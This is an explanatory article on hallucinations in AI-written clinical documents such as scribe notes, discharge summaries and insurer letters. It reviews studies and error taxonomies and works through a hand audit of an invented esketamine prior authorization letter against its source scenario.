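# Hallucination in AI-written clinical documents: kinds of fabrication and how to check them against source data

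## Generated clinical documents and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns it learned in a very large body of text. Hospitals and medical practices now use these models to draft clinical documents, from office visit notes to letters asking an insurer to pay for a drug. The drafts read fluently, but some contain a drug nobody prescribed or an examination nobody performed. This is usually called hallucination. In an audit of clinical text, the word refers fairly narrowly to content that a generated document presents as fact but that the source data contradict or do not support. Source data means everything the model received about the patient, whether a record, a transcript or an invented case.

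*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination more broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. This includes faulty diagnostic reasoning as well as invented facts about a patient. The definition suits a survey of medical AI errors, but it is harder to use in an audit because readers will differ over what is misleading. When auditors compare a document with a transcript, they can at least look for the same sentence.

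### The documents and their sources

AI scribes, also called ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and write the visit note. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes their spread through primary care, outpatient clinics and emergency departments. Many of the notes follow the SOAP layout: subjective (the patient's own account), objective (the findings), assessment (the clinician's) and plan.

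An AI scribe writes its note from the conversation, and sometimes from nothing else. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Two scribes received replayed audio, the third received a transcript, and none received a patient record. In 31.3% of the notes, the researchers found at least one failure that withstood a deliberately hostile review. The figure fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, details that a linked record would have filled in beforehand. Some hallucinations therefore occur when the software fills in a field without the information to do so correctly.

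A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay, and its source is the patient's electronic health record, where the facts are scattered across separate tables of diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and dates. This record is much larger than the transcript of a short visit, so establishing that a fact appears nowhere in it takes far more searching. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks summaries against the record sentence by sentence.

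Letters to insurers make up the remaining group. Prior authorization is the approval a clinic must obtain from an insurer, usually by letter or form, before the insurer will pay for a treatment. An appeal letter contests a refusal, so its source should include the refusal itself. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models write letters for 45 structured scenarios. Each scenario was a synthetic case with fixed fields (diagnosis and code, drug and dose, treatment history, insurer) that served as both the model's input and the key for checking its letter. The researchers withheld one field from the models, the insurer's criteria for refusing the request.

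Insurers differ in what they ask for. As a working list, Awan and Raza required seven elements:

- patient information
- physician information
- the date
- the insurer's name
- the diagnosis with its ICD-10 code
- details of the treatment
- a signature block

They added any regulatory paperwork the treatment requires and checked that each letter listed earlier treatments with dose, duration and reason for stopping, since many insurers pay for an expensive drug only after cheaper ones have failed. This list is their own scoring rubric, not an official rule. It also shows where a model might make up details. Their prompt, as they describe it, supplied the patient's age, sex, insurance plan, diagnosis, requested treatment and history, but no physician's name or date, so a model could fill in those two items only with placeholders or made-up details.

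All of these documents contain codes. ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, assigns codes to diagnoses. CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) and HCPCS (Healthcare Common Procedure Coding System) are American billing codes for procedures, services, supplies and drugs. SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that gives each medical concept a code and records how concepts relate, so that software can match two phrases for the same condition. Awan and Raza's scenarios, as described, included ICD-10 codes but had no field for billing codes. Billing codes still appeared in 45 of the 135 letters, and comparing the letters with the scenarios alone cannot show whether those codes were right.

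### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means agreement with the source data, while factuality means agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. If a record lists a penicillin allergy that the patient never had, a discharge summary that repeats the allergy is faithful but not factual. If a letter requesting the heart drug mavacamten mentions that US regulators approved it in 2022, the statement is true but may well be absent from the patient data the model received.

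A generated document can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, because the source itself may contain errors. Before Awan and Raza ran their models, a review of their scenarios led to corrections across 14 diagnosis codes. If a wrong code had stayed in, a letter that copied it exactly would have passed any comparison with the scenario.

Ye and colleagues limit themselves to faithfulness because it can be verified directly by comparing each sentence with the record. However, the check is only as reliable as the source the auditor uses. With scribes, errors can enter that source before the note is written, because the software first has to transcribe speech. If it mishears a drug name and the note copies the transcript, the note will match the transcript but not the recording, so an auditor who checks only the transcript will miss the error.

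### Contradicting, adding and leaving out

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) apply an older distinction from research on automatic summarization to clinical notes. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In a clinical document, this is typically an altered fact, such as aspirin 81 mg written as aspirin 325 mg. An extrinsic hallucination is a fabrication that adds information the source does not contain, such as an appendectomy in the history of a patient whose record mentions no surgery.

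Published counts do not always cover both halves. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the tests behind the province's approval of 20 AI scribes, in which each vendor's product had processed the same two simulated recordings. Notes from nine of the 20 contained what the auditors labelled hallucinations, such as a referral to therapy or the finding "no masses found" when nobody in the recordings had mentioned either. Notes from 12 of the 20 named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The auditors filed those under "incorrect information". On the definition used here a wrong drug is a hallucination too, so anyone who quotes nine in 20 as the hallucination figure has left out the altered prescriptions. (Both figures count vendors. With two recordings each, they give little idea of how often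 any one product fails.)

Omission is a different kind of error, in which the document leaves out something from the source that belongs in it. In the Ontario tests, 17 of the 20 products missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. An auditor who checks a note claim by claim will not find omissions, because there is no claim to check. To find them, the auditor has to list what matters in the source and look for each item in the note.

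Totals that combine omissions with hallucinations do not measure how often a model hallucinates. The 31.3% that Fox and colleagues report covers failures of every sort, and omissions make up 23.1% of their verified findings. Automated reviewers can also fail to separate the two. Fox and colleagues cite a test by the British medicines regulator in which a language model judging radiology summaries treated omissions as a lack of grounding in the source, while radiologists kept the two apart.

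Leaving out a word can produce a false claim. If the software drops "no" from "no history of diabetes", the note contradicts the source. A false claim in the note counts as a hallucination, however the software produced it.

### The five results of a cross-check

A cross-check compares each claim in a document with the source data and records the result. A claim is the smallest statement that an auditor can check by itself, such as one drug with one dose. Ye and colleagues instead grade whole sentences, so a sentence with four correct details and one wrong dose receives the same grade as a sentence that is wrong throughout.

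The auditor's findings fall into five categories. The table illustrates them with a small invented case, based partly on examples from the two papers whose scales appear alongside. In the transcript, the patient takes Glucophage, 500 mg twice a day, and denies drinking alcohol. Nobody names a diagnosis or mentions an operation.

| Result | When it applies | Example claim in the note | Grade in Ye and colleagues | Tier in Vachhani and colleagues |
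|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source holds the same fact, in the same or equivalent words | Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily (Glucophage is a brand of metformin) | E1 | 1, 2a, 2b |
| Contradicted | The source holds a fact that rules the claim out | Drinks alcohol at weekends | E4 | 5 |
| Reasonable inference | Nobody stated the claim, but a clinician would draw it from what the source holds | Has diabetes | E2 | 3 |
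| Outside fact | The claim is not in the source, and only an external reference can settle it | The insurer pays for newer drugs only after metformin has failed | none | none |
| Unsupported | The claim concerns the patient, and nothing in the source bears it out | Had an appendectomy | E3 | 4 |

Ye and colleagues first check whether a sentence conflicts with the record. Any conflict gets the worst grade, even if other evidence supports the sentence. They then ask whether the support is strong enough, and last whether it is explicit or indirect. The same order works for the five results. Checking for conflict first stops an auditor from accepting a plausible inference that the patient has denied.

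An auditor can show that the source contradicts a claim by citing a single passage, but has to search the whole source before calling a claim unsupported. Vachhani and colleagues found that their first automated judge would flag a penicillin allergy in the plan section of a note as unsupported even when the allergy was among the facts the patient had reported. Their revised judge compares every claim with the facts from all sections.

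Contradicted and unsupported claims are hallucinations. Reasonable inferences need a separate category because researchers disagree on whether they are errors, and counting them as errors changes the hallucination rate substantially. These inferences still need checking. A patient on metformin may not have diabetes, for example, because doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a vendor of clinical documentation software, count reasonable inferences as supported.

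The line between their two lowest tiers is unclear. They describe "speculated overreach" as a claim with no basis in the conversation, but their example is a note of family diabetes for a patient who had reported no family history, which, read plainly, is a contradiction. The claim is a hallucination either way, but an auditor should record contradiction, the stronger finding, where the source supports it.

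The definition does not fit outside facts well. Taken literally, it would count the true sentence about mavacamten's approval as a hallucination, since nothing in the patient's data supports it. It is more sensible to check such a claim against the drug label, the published trial or the insurer's policy before judging it, and to count it as a hallucination if the reference does not support it. Neither of the two scales in the table has a category for these claims. That matters less for visit notes than for letters to insurers, which use trials and policies as evidence. About half of Awan and Raza's letters cited a clinical trial. Some of those trials were already in the scenario, and a citation copied from there is supported, but a trial missing from the letter's scenario would be an outside fact.

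### Errors that reached patients

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) began after patients told the watchdog's local branches that AI scribes were putting errors into medical records. Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and separately invited people to describe their experiences, which brought in 44 stories. Several came from patients who had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, reported a wrong diagnosis in a summary they had received and was told it was a typo. The clinic eventually corrected it.

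People chose whether to send in a story, so the 44 stories cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and Healthwatch England itself considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. One respondent had found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. The stories do show that wrong claims got past the clinician's review and reached the patient. These errors are also hard for an outsider to classify afterwards. Without a record of the conversation behind the misdiagnosis, nobody can tell whether the summary contradicted the clinician's words or added a diagnosis that never came up.

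The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which retells a Guardian report on a later Healthwatch warning, describes three errors. In the first, a test result of "null demyelination" lost the word "null", so the patient appeared to have nerve damage, a claim contradicted by the original result. In the second, the summary omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The third recorded a doctor's advice to continue Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. That claim is unsupported and, on the facts given, a fabrication. The Prozac case does not fit the article's conclusion that no hallucinated fact misled anyone and that the software had only rendered real sentences slightly wrong.

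*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026), drawing on reporting by Australia's ABC, describes a more damaging claim that an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, found in a letter from her urologist to her family doctor. The letter said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and offered this as a possible explanation for earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter would affect her case. The urologist apologised, corrected the letter and attributed the error to dictation or transcription, but could not determine exactly how it happened.

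## The categories of fabrication

Sorting hallucinations by subject helps an auditor choose the source to check each one against. An auditor can use a patient's record to check whether anyone prescribed a drug named in a letter, but not whether a clinical trial exists. In their March 2026 study of letters to insurers, Awan and Raza looked for five kinds of content: drugs that the scenario did not contain, invented trials or citations, clinical values absent from the input, diagnosis codes substituted for the ones provided, and fabricated details of insurer policy.

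They describe each kind in only a few words, so the table adds examples from an invented case. A doctor wants to prescribe adalimumab, an expensive injected drug, for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's drug history follows one of Awan and Raza's scenarios: methotrexate 20 mg a week for 18 months and hydroxychloroquine for six months. The insurer pays for adalimumab once two conventional drugs have failed. The case includes no laboratory results.

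| Category | Definition | Example in the letter | What settles it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | A drug name that the source does not contain | Sulfasalazine, stopped after three months | The drug fields and treatment history | The insurer relies on a treatment failure that never happened, or a later doctor avoids a drug the patient never took |
| Trial or citation | A trial or reference that does not exist | A named trial that no registry or journal lists | The scenario, then a registry or the publication itself | The request rests on evidence nobody can find, and the insurer has reason to doubt the rest |
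| Clinical value | A laboratory result, score or dose absent from the source | C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) of 42 mg/L | The scenario or the laboratory record | The disease looks more or less severe than it is, or a wrong dose gets copied into an order |
| Diagnosis code | An ICD-10 code other than the one supplied | M06.9, unspecified rheumatoid arthritis, in place of the more specific M05.79 | The code field, then the official code list | The insurer delays or refuses the request because the code does not match its criteria |
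| Insurer policy | A rule that the insurer does not have | "The plan requires failure of three conventional drugs" | The insurer's current policy | An eligible patient looks ineligible, or takes a third drug for no reason |

The policy category is awkward to apply to Awan and Raza's own letters. The models never saw the insurers' criteria, but letters could earn up to two points for addressing them. A letter could therefore score well by stating a rule that was not in the model's input, and only the insurer's policy can show whether that rule is real.

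Invented values also appear in software built for hospitals. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwanese hospitals whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record, though it might have been calculated correctly from real readings. The developers tightened the prompts and required nurses to confirm every handover note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

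### How a claim departs from the source

Four of the five categories cover content that does not appear in the source or does not exist in the world. The fifth, diagnosis codes, covers alterations, because the prompt always supplied a code for the model to copy. But models can alter drugs and values too, so it makes sense to record what a claim is about separately from how it departs from the source. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven classes of medical hallucination, one of which combines neglect, distortion and fabrication of the supplied context. A total for that class would not show whether a model had dropped facts, changed them or made them up.

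Four departures cover most cases. In the arthritis example they would look like this:

- **Invented:** the letter gives a C-reactive protein result, and the source has no laboratory results at all.
- **Altered:** the letter has methotrexate at 25 mg a week instead of 20 mg.
- **Attached to the wrong person or time:** the source mentions a sister with psoriasis, and the letter gives the psoriasis to the patient.
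- **Changed in status:** the doctor is asking for permission to start adalimumab, and in the letter the patient is already taking it.

Wrong attachments and changes of status are easy to miss because the key words appear in the source. A search for "psoriasis" or "adalimumab" finds a match in both documents. The auditor has to read the context to check who has psoriasis, or whether the patient has received the drug yet.

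*Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, treats misattribution as a separate class from intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. It has no class for changes of status, in which a note records a plan as completed or keeps a decision that the clinician took back. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, the clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint) and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but two different scribes recorded that the splint had been applied. Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any category they had taken from earlier studies of scribes. This is a gap in those schemes, but one consultation cannot show how common the error is.

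### Two earlier ways of sorting errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by how they depart from the source, whatever their subject. Its 18 experiments each used 25 consultation transcripts, and most changed the prompt or the workflow from the previous experiment. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes against the transcripts sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%.

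The study has four classes:

- **Fabrication (82 sentences):** the transcript contains no evidence for the information.
- **Negation (56):** the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- **Contextual (33):** the note mixes up separate topics, for instance by moving a recently missed dose into the past medical history.
- **Causality (20):** the model guesses at a cause, such as stress for a chest pain that the doctor had left unexplained.

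Fabrication corresponds fairly well to "invented" and negation to "altered", and contextual errors are mostly facts attached to the wrong thing. Causal claims are harder to place because the patient may have both the stress and the chest pain, with only the link between them made up. An auditor can treat that link as the claim and call it invented. The scheme has no class for a change of status, so a planned test written up as completed would probably have been classed as fabrication.

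Omissions were more common than hallucinations in this study, affecting 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but they were less often serious. The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that other staff act on.

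The 1.47% rate looks small partly because it is measured per sentence. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. The rate also averages very different experiments, so it is not the error rate of any particular product. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's own product.

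Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) sorted errors mainly by subject in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. The models they used, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, but their labelling rules are still useful. Two sixth-year medical students marked every error in 100 patient summaries written by doctors and 100 written by models, using eleven labels. Nine were for unsupported facts (condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word and other), one was for facts that contradict the source, and one was for facts that contradict general medical knowledge.

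The students found 286 hallucinations in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the models'. They compared each summary with only one section of the hospital record, the "brief hospital course", and the doctors knew a good deal that this section left out, so the higher count does not mean that doctors make more things up. An auditor who checks a document against only part of its source will inflate the count in the same way.

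Even with nine subjects to choose from, 44 of the models' 114 errors were labelled "unsupported word", the label for phrases that fit none of the more specific headings. Working separately, both students marked only 59% of the errors in the models' summaries and chose the same label for 56% of those, so they agreed on both the error and its label about a third of the time. A longer list of categories can describe errors more precisely, but two auditors are less likely to choose the same labels from it.

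### The 2026 census of scribe notes

The August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues combines a fixed set of error classes with groups derived from the errors found. It covers 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British general practice with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient encounters and 40 written by the researchers.

A language model searched each of the 565 notes from the three scribes twelve times, eleven times for one known type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that remained came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This share ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from, so a different mix of sources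 would have changed the overall figure.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12. They also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. Without knowing which these were, they judged all 13 to be errors. This suggests the models' standard was strict, and a more lenient instruction raised the number of findings considerably.

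Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings include duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder matching method put the number between 352 and 529. Of the 618 findings, 207 were wrong statements, 181 were additions, 143 were omissions, 46 were irrelevant or misplaced text, and 41 did not fit any class.

The researchers also sorted 563 findings into 17 groups by the similarity of their descriptions. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication lists. The table shows ten of the groups that concern neither drugs nor laboratory results. The last column classifies each group by the four departures described above and is not part of the census.

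| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy | Invented |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has no diagnosis | None (omission) |
| Calendar dates for relative times | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 | Invented |
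| History written up as examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produces physical examination findings | Changed in status |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed | Changed in status |
| Invented or reversed symptom details | 28 | 12 | The symptoms affect the patient's sleep, which nobody mentioned | Invented or altered |
| Counselling or history-taking that did not happen | 20 | 8 | The doctor asks about advice from an earlier doctor, and the note has the advice as given at this visit | Changed in status or invented |
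| Wrong relative in the family history | 18 | 1 | A grandmother's breast cancer becomes the mother's | Wrong person |
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | A patient with inflamed knees denies any swelling | Altered |
| Retracted device recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | The thumb splint | Changed in status |

The number of consultations matters as much as the number of findings. All 18 findings about the wrong relative come from one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. The missing diagnoses all came from one product and probably reflect the layout of its notes.

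### What the five categories leave out

Judging by the group labels, 335 of the 563 grouped findings (about 60%) are not omissions and fit none of Awan and Raza's five categories. The comparison is slightly unfair, since those categories were meant for letters written from a tidy scenario, not for notes written from a conversation. Still, an auditor who used them for scribe notes would miss most of the findings in the census, and some of the gaps affect letters too.

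**Patient identity** is the largest gap. The 93 findings correspond to about 49 distinct errors, and a linked patient record would have prevented many of them. Awan and Raza's prompt, as described, also lacked a patient name. Their scoring rubric required patient information, so a made-up name could have counted as a complete entry.

**Dates** are harder to judge, because a scribe that knows the date of the visit can correctly work out the date of "yesterday". In the census, the scribes apparently counted back from the day the researchers ran the software, and the resulting dates appeared in the notes as fact. The reviewing models rated only two of these 44 findings as highly important, but a separate grading for clinical consequences put 12 in its most serious class. A wrong start date in a letter to an insurer could make an 18-month course of methotrexate look too short to count as a proper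 attempt.

**Examinations that never happened** are more worrying, because a later reader will assume a clinician observed the findings. During one telephone call in the census, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still included a physical examination section that described the rash. The transcripts of all ten consultations in this group show that nobody examined the patient. Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. A reviewer can check a single note quickly, though, because any physical examination recorded for a telephone call needs an explanation.

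**Billing codes** fall outside the diagnosis-code category, which covers only codes that replace a supplied one. Awan and Raza supplied no billing codes, so the ones in their letters had nothing to replace. The census does not cover them either, because Fox and colleagues deliberately left drug and code terminology out of their searches. They point out that such errors may still be present even though they were not measured. Other administrative details have the same problem. Twelve of Awan and Raza's letters requested a specific period of approval and 19 named a place of service, but the prompt as described had no field for either.

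**Diagnoses written in words** also have no obvious category. If the letter about the arthritis patient mentioned osteoporosis without a code, the error would not be a substituted code, a new drug or an invented value. Yet unsupported conditions were the second most common error that Hegselmann and colleagues found in the models' summaries, accounting for 27 of 114 errors.

An auditor of letters should therefore add identity, dates, administrative details and diagnoses written in words to the original five categories. Visit notes also need categories for examinations, tests and procedures.

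### Claims that fit two categories

A wrong dose is the most common source of confusion. Awan and Raza count doses as clinical values, while Hegselmann and colleagues count them as part of the medication. Either choice works, but an auditor has to make it before starting, and nobody should compare "drug errors" across two audits that chose differently. With doses filed under clinical values, the following rules settle most overlaps:

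1. If the source does not contain the drug at all, record one invented drug. Do not add a second error for its dose.
2. If the drug is right but the dose differs from the source, record one altered value. If the source gives no dose, the value is invented.
3. Before calling a value invented, look for it elsewhere in the source. A methotrexate dose of 15 mg may be what the patient took last year, which makes it a real value attached to the wrong time.
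4. If the diagnosis is right in words and wrong in code, record a code error. If both are wrong in the same way, record one wrong diagnosis.
5. If a sentence mixes subjects, file each claim under the reference that settles it. "The insurer accepts this trial as sufficient evidence" is a claim about policy, and whether the trial exists is a separate question.
6. If the source has a test as planned and the document has it as done, record a change of status. A result for that test is a further claim, and an invented one.

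For difficult sentences, Hegselmann and colleagues have annotators prefer the reading with the fewest errors, then the one that marks the least text, and finally the label that comes first in the list. Annotators also distinguish a dose that the source does not give from one that it contradicts. If a summary lists aspirin at 81 mg, the label is "contradicted fact" when the record has 300 mg and "unsupported medication" when the record has no dose.

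The study's guidelines do not apply this distinction consistently. For example, when a summary reports no blood clots in the leg after a scan had found one, they label the error an unsupported condition, even though it contradicts the record. "Contradicted fact" also comes after all nine unsupported labels, so an error that fits both kinds gets an unsupported label. The study's counts of contradictions, 15 in the doctors' summaries and seven in the models', are therefore probably too low. Checking for conflict first, as in the cross-check, avoids this.

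Auditors also need a rule for counting repeated errors, such as a wrong methotrexate dose of 25 mg that appears in a letter's history, argument and closing summary. Hegselmann and colleagues mark an error every time it appears, so they would count three. To estimate distinct errors, Fox and colleagues grouped findings that a single correction to the note would fix. Their rule would count one error in this letter, even though someone would have to correct the dose in three places. It suits an auditor who wants to know how many separate mistakes the model made.

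## Checking a document by hand against a structured scenario

An auditor who checks a letter by hand works in two directions, first tracing each claim in the letter to a field of the scenario, then going through the fields to see what the letter left out. The steps are:

1. Have a clinician verify the scenario, then freeze it by saving a dated copy that nobody edits.
2. Record exactly which fields the model received, along with its instructions.
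3. Split the letter into claims.
4. Enter each claim in a table with its category, the source field that bears on it, the result and the severity of any error.
5. Have a second reviewer grade the same claims without seeing the first reviewer's entries.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, and keep both original entries.
7. Read from the scenario to the letter and record anything important that is missing.

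Take an invented case. A psychiatrist wants an insurer to pay for esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not improved with other drugs. The scenario has these fields:

- **Diagnosis:** recurrent severe depression, F33.2
- **Treatment history:** escitalopram 20 mg for 8 weeks, then venlafaxine XR 225 mg for 10 weeks
- **PHQ-9:** 21 (a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse)
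- **Request:** esketamine
- **Insurer policy:** none supplied

### Preparing the scenario

If the scenario contains an error, the check passes a letter that copies it and fails one that avoids it. Awan and Raza corrected their 45 scenarios in two rounds. A clinical review corrected 14 diagnosis codes and updated drug doses to match current guidelines, and a later audit found six more errors. These included a code for a manic episode, F31.10, which they changed to F31.13 to specify that the episode was severe; a miscalculated CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation; and a code for pulmonary hypertension that they considered outdated.

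If each of the first 14 codes belonged to a different scenario, nearly a third of the set started with a wrong code. The miscalculated score is easy to miss because a wrong total looks like any other number, so reviewers should recalculate scores from the patient's details.

The auditor then generates the letters from the frozen copy. If someone corrects the scenario afterwards, the auditor has to generate the letters again or keep comparing the old letters with the frozen copy. Otherwise, a letter that correctly copied the old code will look as if the model had changed the code.

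When a language model helped write the scenarios, someone should also check them as a set. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England used GPT-4o to build 70 synthetic patients with 20 to 50 hospital notes each. During development, the model gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. Each patient would have looked normal alone, but the set would have been useless for checking allergies, because a model that wrote "allergic to penicillin" in every document would nearly always be right. The team now draws each patient's allergy at random, according to how common each allergy is nationally. They plan three levels of validation, and only the highest, Gold, includes a clinician's review of the data. The version they had released by June 2026 was Silver, the middle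 level.

A scenario can contain more than the prompt, so the auditor needs the list of fields the model received. If a letter correctly states one of the insurer's criteria that Awan and Raza withheld from the model, the auditor can confirm it from the scenario, but the model must have learned it in training or guessed it. That claim should not count as supported by the source data.

An auditor should also record the model's instructions. Awan and Raza's prompt told the model that it was a prior authorization specialist with expertise in US insurance requirements, which is likely to produce statements about insurers' rules. Some prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested discouraged unsupported statements by telling the model to write "not mentioned" wherever the transcript lacked the information. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for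 studies of medical summaries, ask researchers to publish their prompts in full. The auditor should note the model's version and settings as well, in case the vendor updates the model during the audit.

### The letter and its table

Suppose the model returns this:

> I am requesting esketamine for my patient, who has recurrent severe depression (F33.1) and a PHQ-9 score of 24. Citalopram 20 mg for 8 weeks and venlafaxine XR 225 mg for 10 weeks did not help enough. The TRANSFORM-2 trial showed that esketamine works in such patients. Your plan covers esketamine once two antidepressants have failed.

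These four sentences contain eleven claims. Each drug and its dose make one claim, and the length of treatment makes another, because a model can get one right and the other wrong. A single word can add a claim. If the letter had said that the score "remains" 24, it would also have implied an earlier score of about 24, but the scenario has no earlier score.

After both reviewers have finished and settled their differences, the table looks like this:

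| No. | Claim in the letter | Category | Source field | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request is for esketamine | Drug | Request: esketamine | Supported | None |
| 2 | Recurrent severe depression | Diagnosis in words | Diagnosis: recurrent severe depression | Supported | None |
| 3 | F33.1 | Diagnosis code | Diagnosis: F33.2 | Contradicted | Major |
| 4 | PHQ-9 of 24 | Clinical value | PHQ-9: 21 | Contradicted | Minor |
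| 5 | Citalopram 20 mg | Drug | History: escitalopram 20 mg | Contradicted | Major |
| 6 | First drug taken for 8 weeks | Date or duration | History: 8 weeks | Supported | None |
| 7 | Venlafaxine XR 225 mg | Drug | History: venlafaxine XR 225 mg | Supported | None |
| 8 | Second drug taken for 10 weeks | Date or duration | History: 10 weeks | Supported | None |
| 9 | Neither drug helped enough | Treatment outcome | History: no outcome given | Reasonable inference | Clinician to confirm |
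| 10 | TRANSFORM-2 showed that esketamine works | Trial or citation | None | Outside fact | Open |
| 11 | The plan covers esketamine after two failures | Insurer policy | None | Outside fact | Open |

The table grades errors as major or minor, as Asgari and colleagues do. For a letter to an insurer, major errors should include those that could change the insurer's decision, since a refusal also affects the patient's treatment. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on orthodontic questions in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They explain that a plain count is not enough because it gives the same weight to a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

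**Citalopram (row 5)** is a closely related but separate drug from escitalopram. The letter gives it escitalopram's dose, duration and place in the history, so the model altered a source fact rather than inventing a third treatment. The error is easy to miss by eye, and a simple software search could also miss it because "citalopram" appears inside "escitalopram". It counts as major because 20 mg is the highest recommended dose of escitalopram in the United States but only the starting dose of citalopram, so an insurer could decide that the patient never had a proper trial of the first drug.

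**The code (row 3)** is wrong, though the written diagnosis is right. F33.1 stands for a moderate episode. An insurer that reads only the code could conclude the patient is not ill enough for esketamine.

**The treatment outcome (row 9)** is a reasonable inference. The scenario lists two drugs and how long the patient took them, but not the outcome. A PHQ-9 score of 21 and a request for another treatment suggest that neither drug worked well enough, but the patient could have stopped one because of side effects. The insurer's decision may depend on the outcome, so the psychiatrist should confirm it before the letter goes out.

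The last two rows need an outside reference because the scenario contains no trials or insurer policy. The auditor can tell from the scenario that the model added both claims, but not whether they are true. TRANSFORM-2 is a real trial of esketamine, but an invented trial with an equally convincing name would have produced the same row. For row 10, the auditor has to find the published trial and check that it supports the sentence. For row 11, the auditor needs the version of this patient's plan policy that applies on the date of the letter.

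One cancer letter that Awan and Raza reviewed by hand cited the KEYNOTE-024 trial. The scenario already included that trial, which was enough to show that the model had not added it. They describe checking drug names, doses, clinical values and trial citations by hand, but they do not mention looking up insurers' rules, which the scenarios could not have settled for every plan.

Until someone closes rows 10 and 11, the letter has three hallucinations in eleven claims. The final number could be as high as five.

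### The second reviewer

Khoruzhaya and colleagues require at least two independent experts for each review and ask researchers to state how they resolve disagreements. Both reviewers need the same list of claims so that their tables can be compared, and the simplest way to do this is to agree on the list first and then grade separately. Each reviewer should still read the whole letter, since any claim missing from the list would otherwise go unchecked.

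In the esketamine case, suppose the two reviewers agree that the PHQ-9 score is wrong but disagree about how much it matters. The first calls the error minor because 21 and 24 both fall in the questionnaire's "severe" range. The second calls it major because doctors often define a response to treatment as a 50% drop in the score. A later score of 12 would be a 50% drop from 24 but only a 43% drop from 21, so the wrong starting score could make esketamine appear to have worked.

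If a senior clinician has the final say, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, they might choose "minor" because the psychiatrist would measure progress from the patient's chart, where the score is still 21. The reason should go into the table, because another clinician could reasonably decide the other way.

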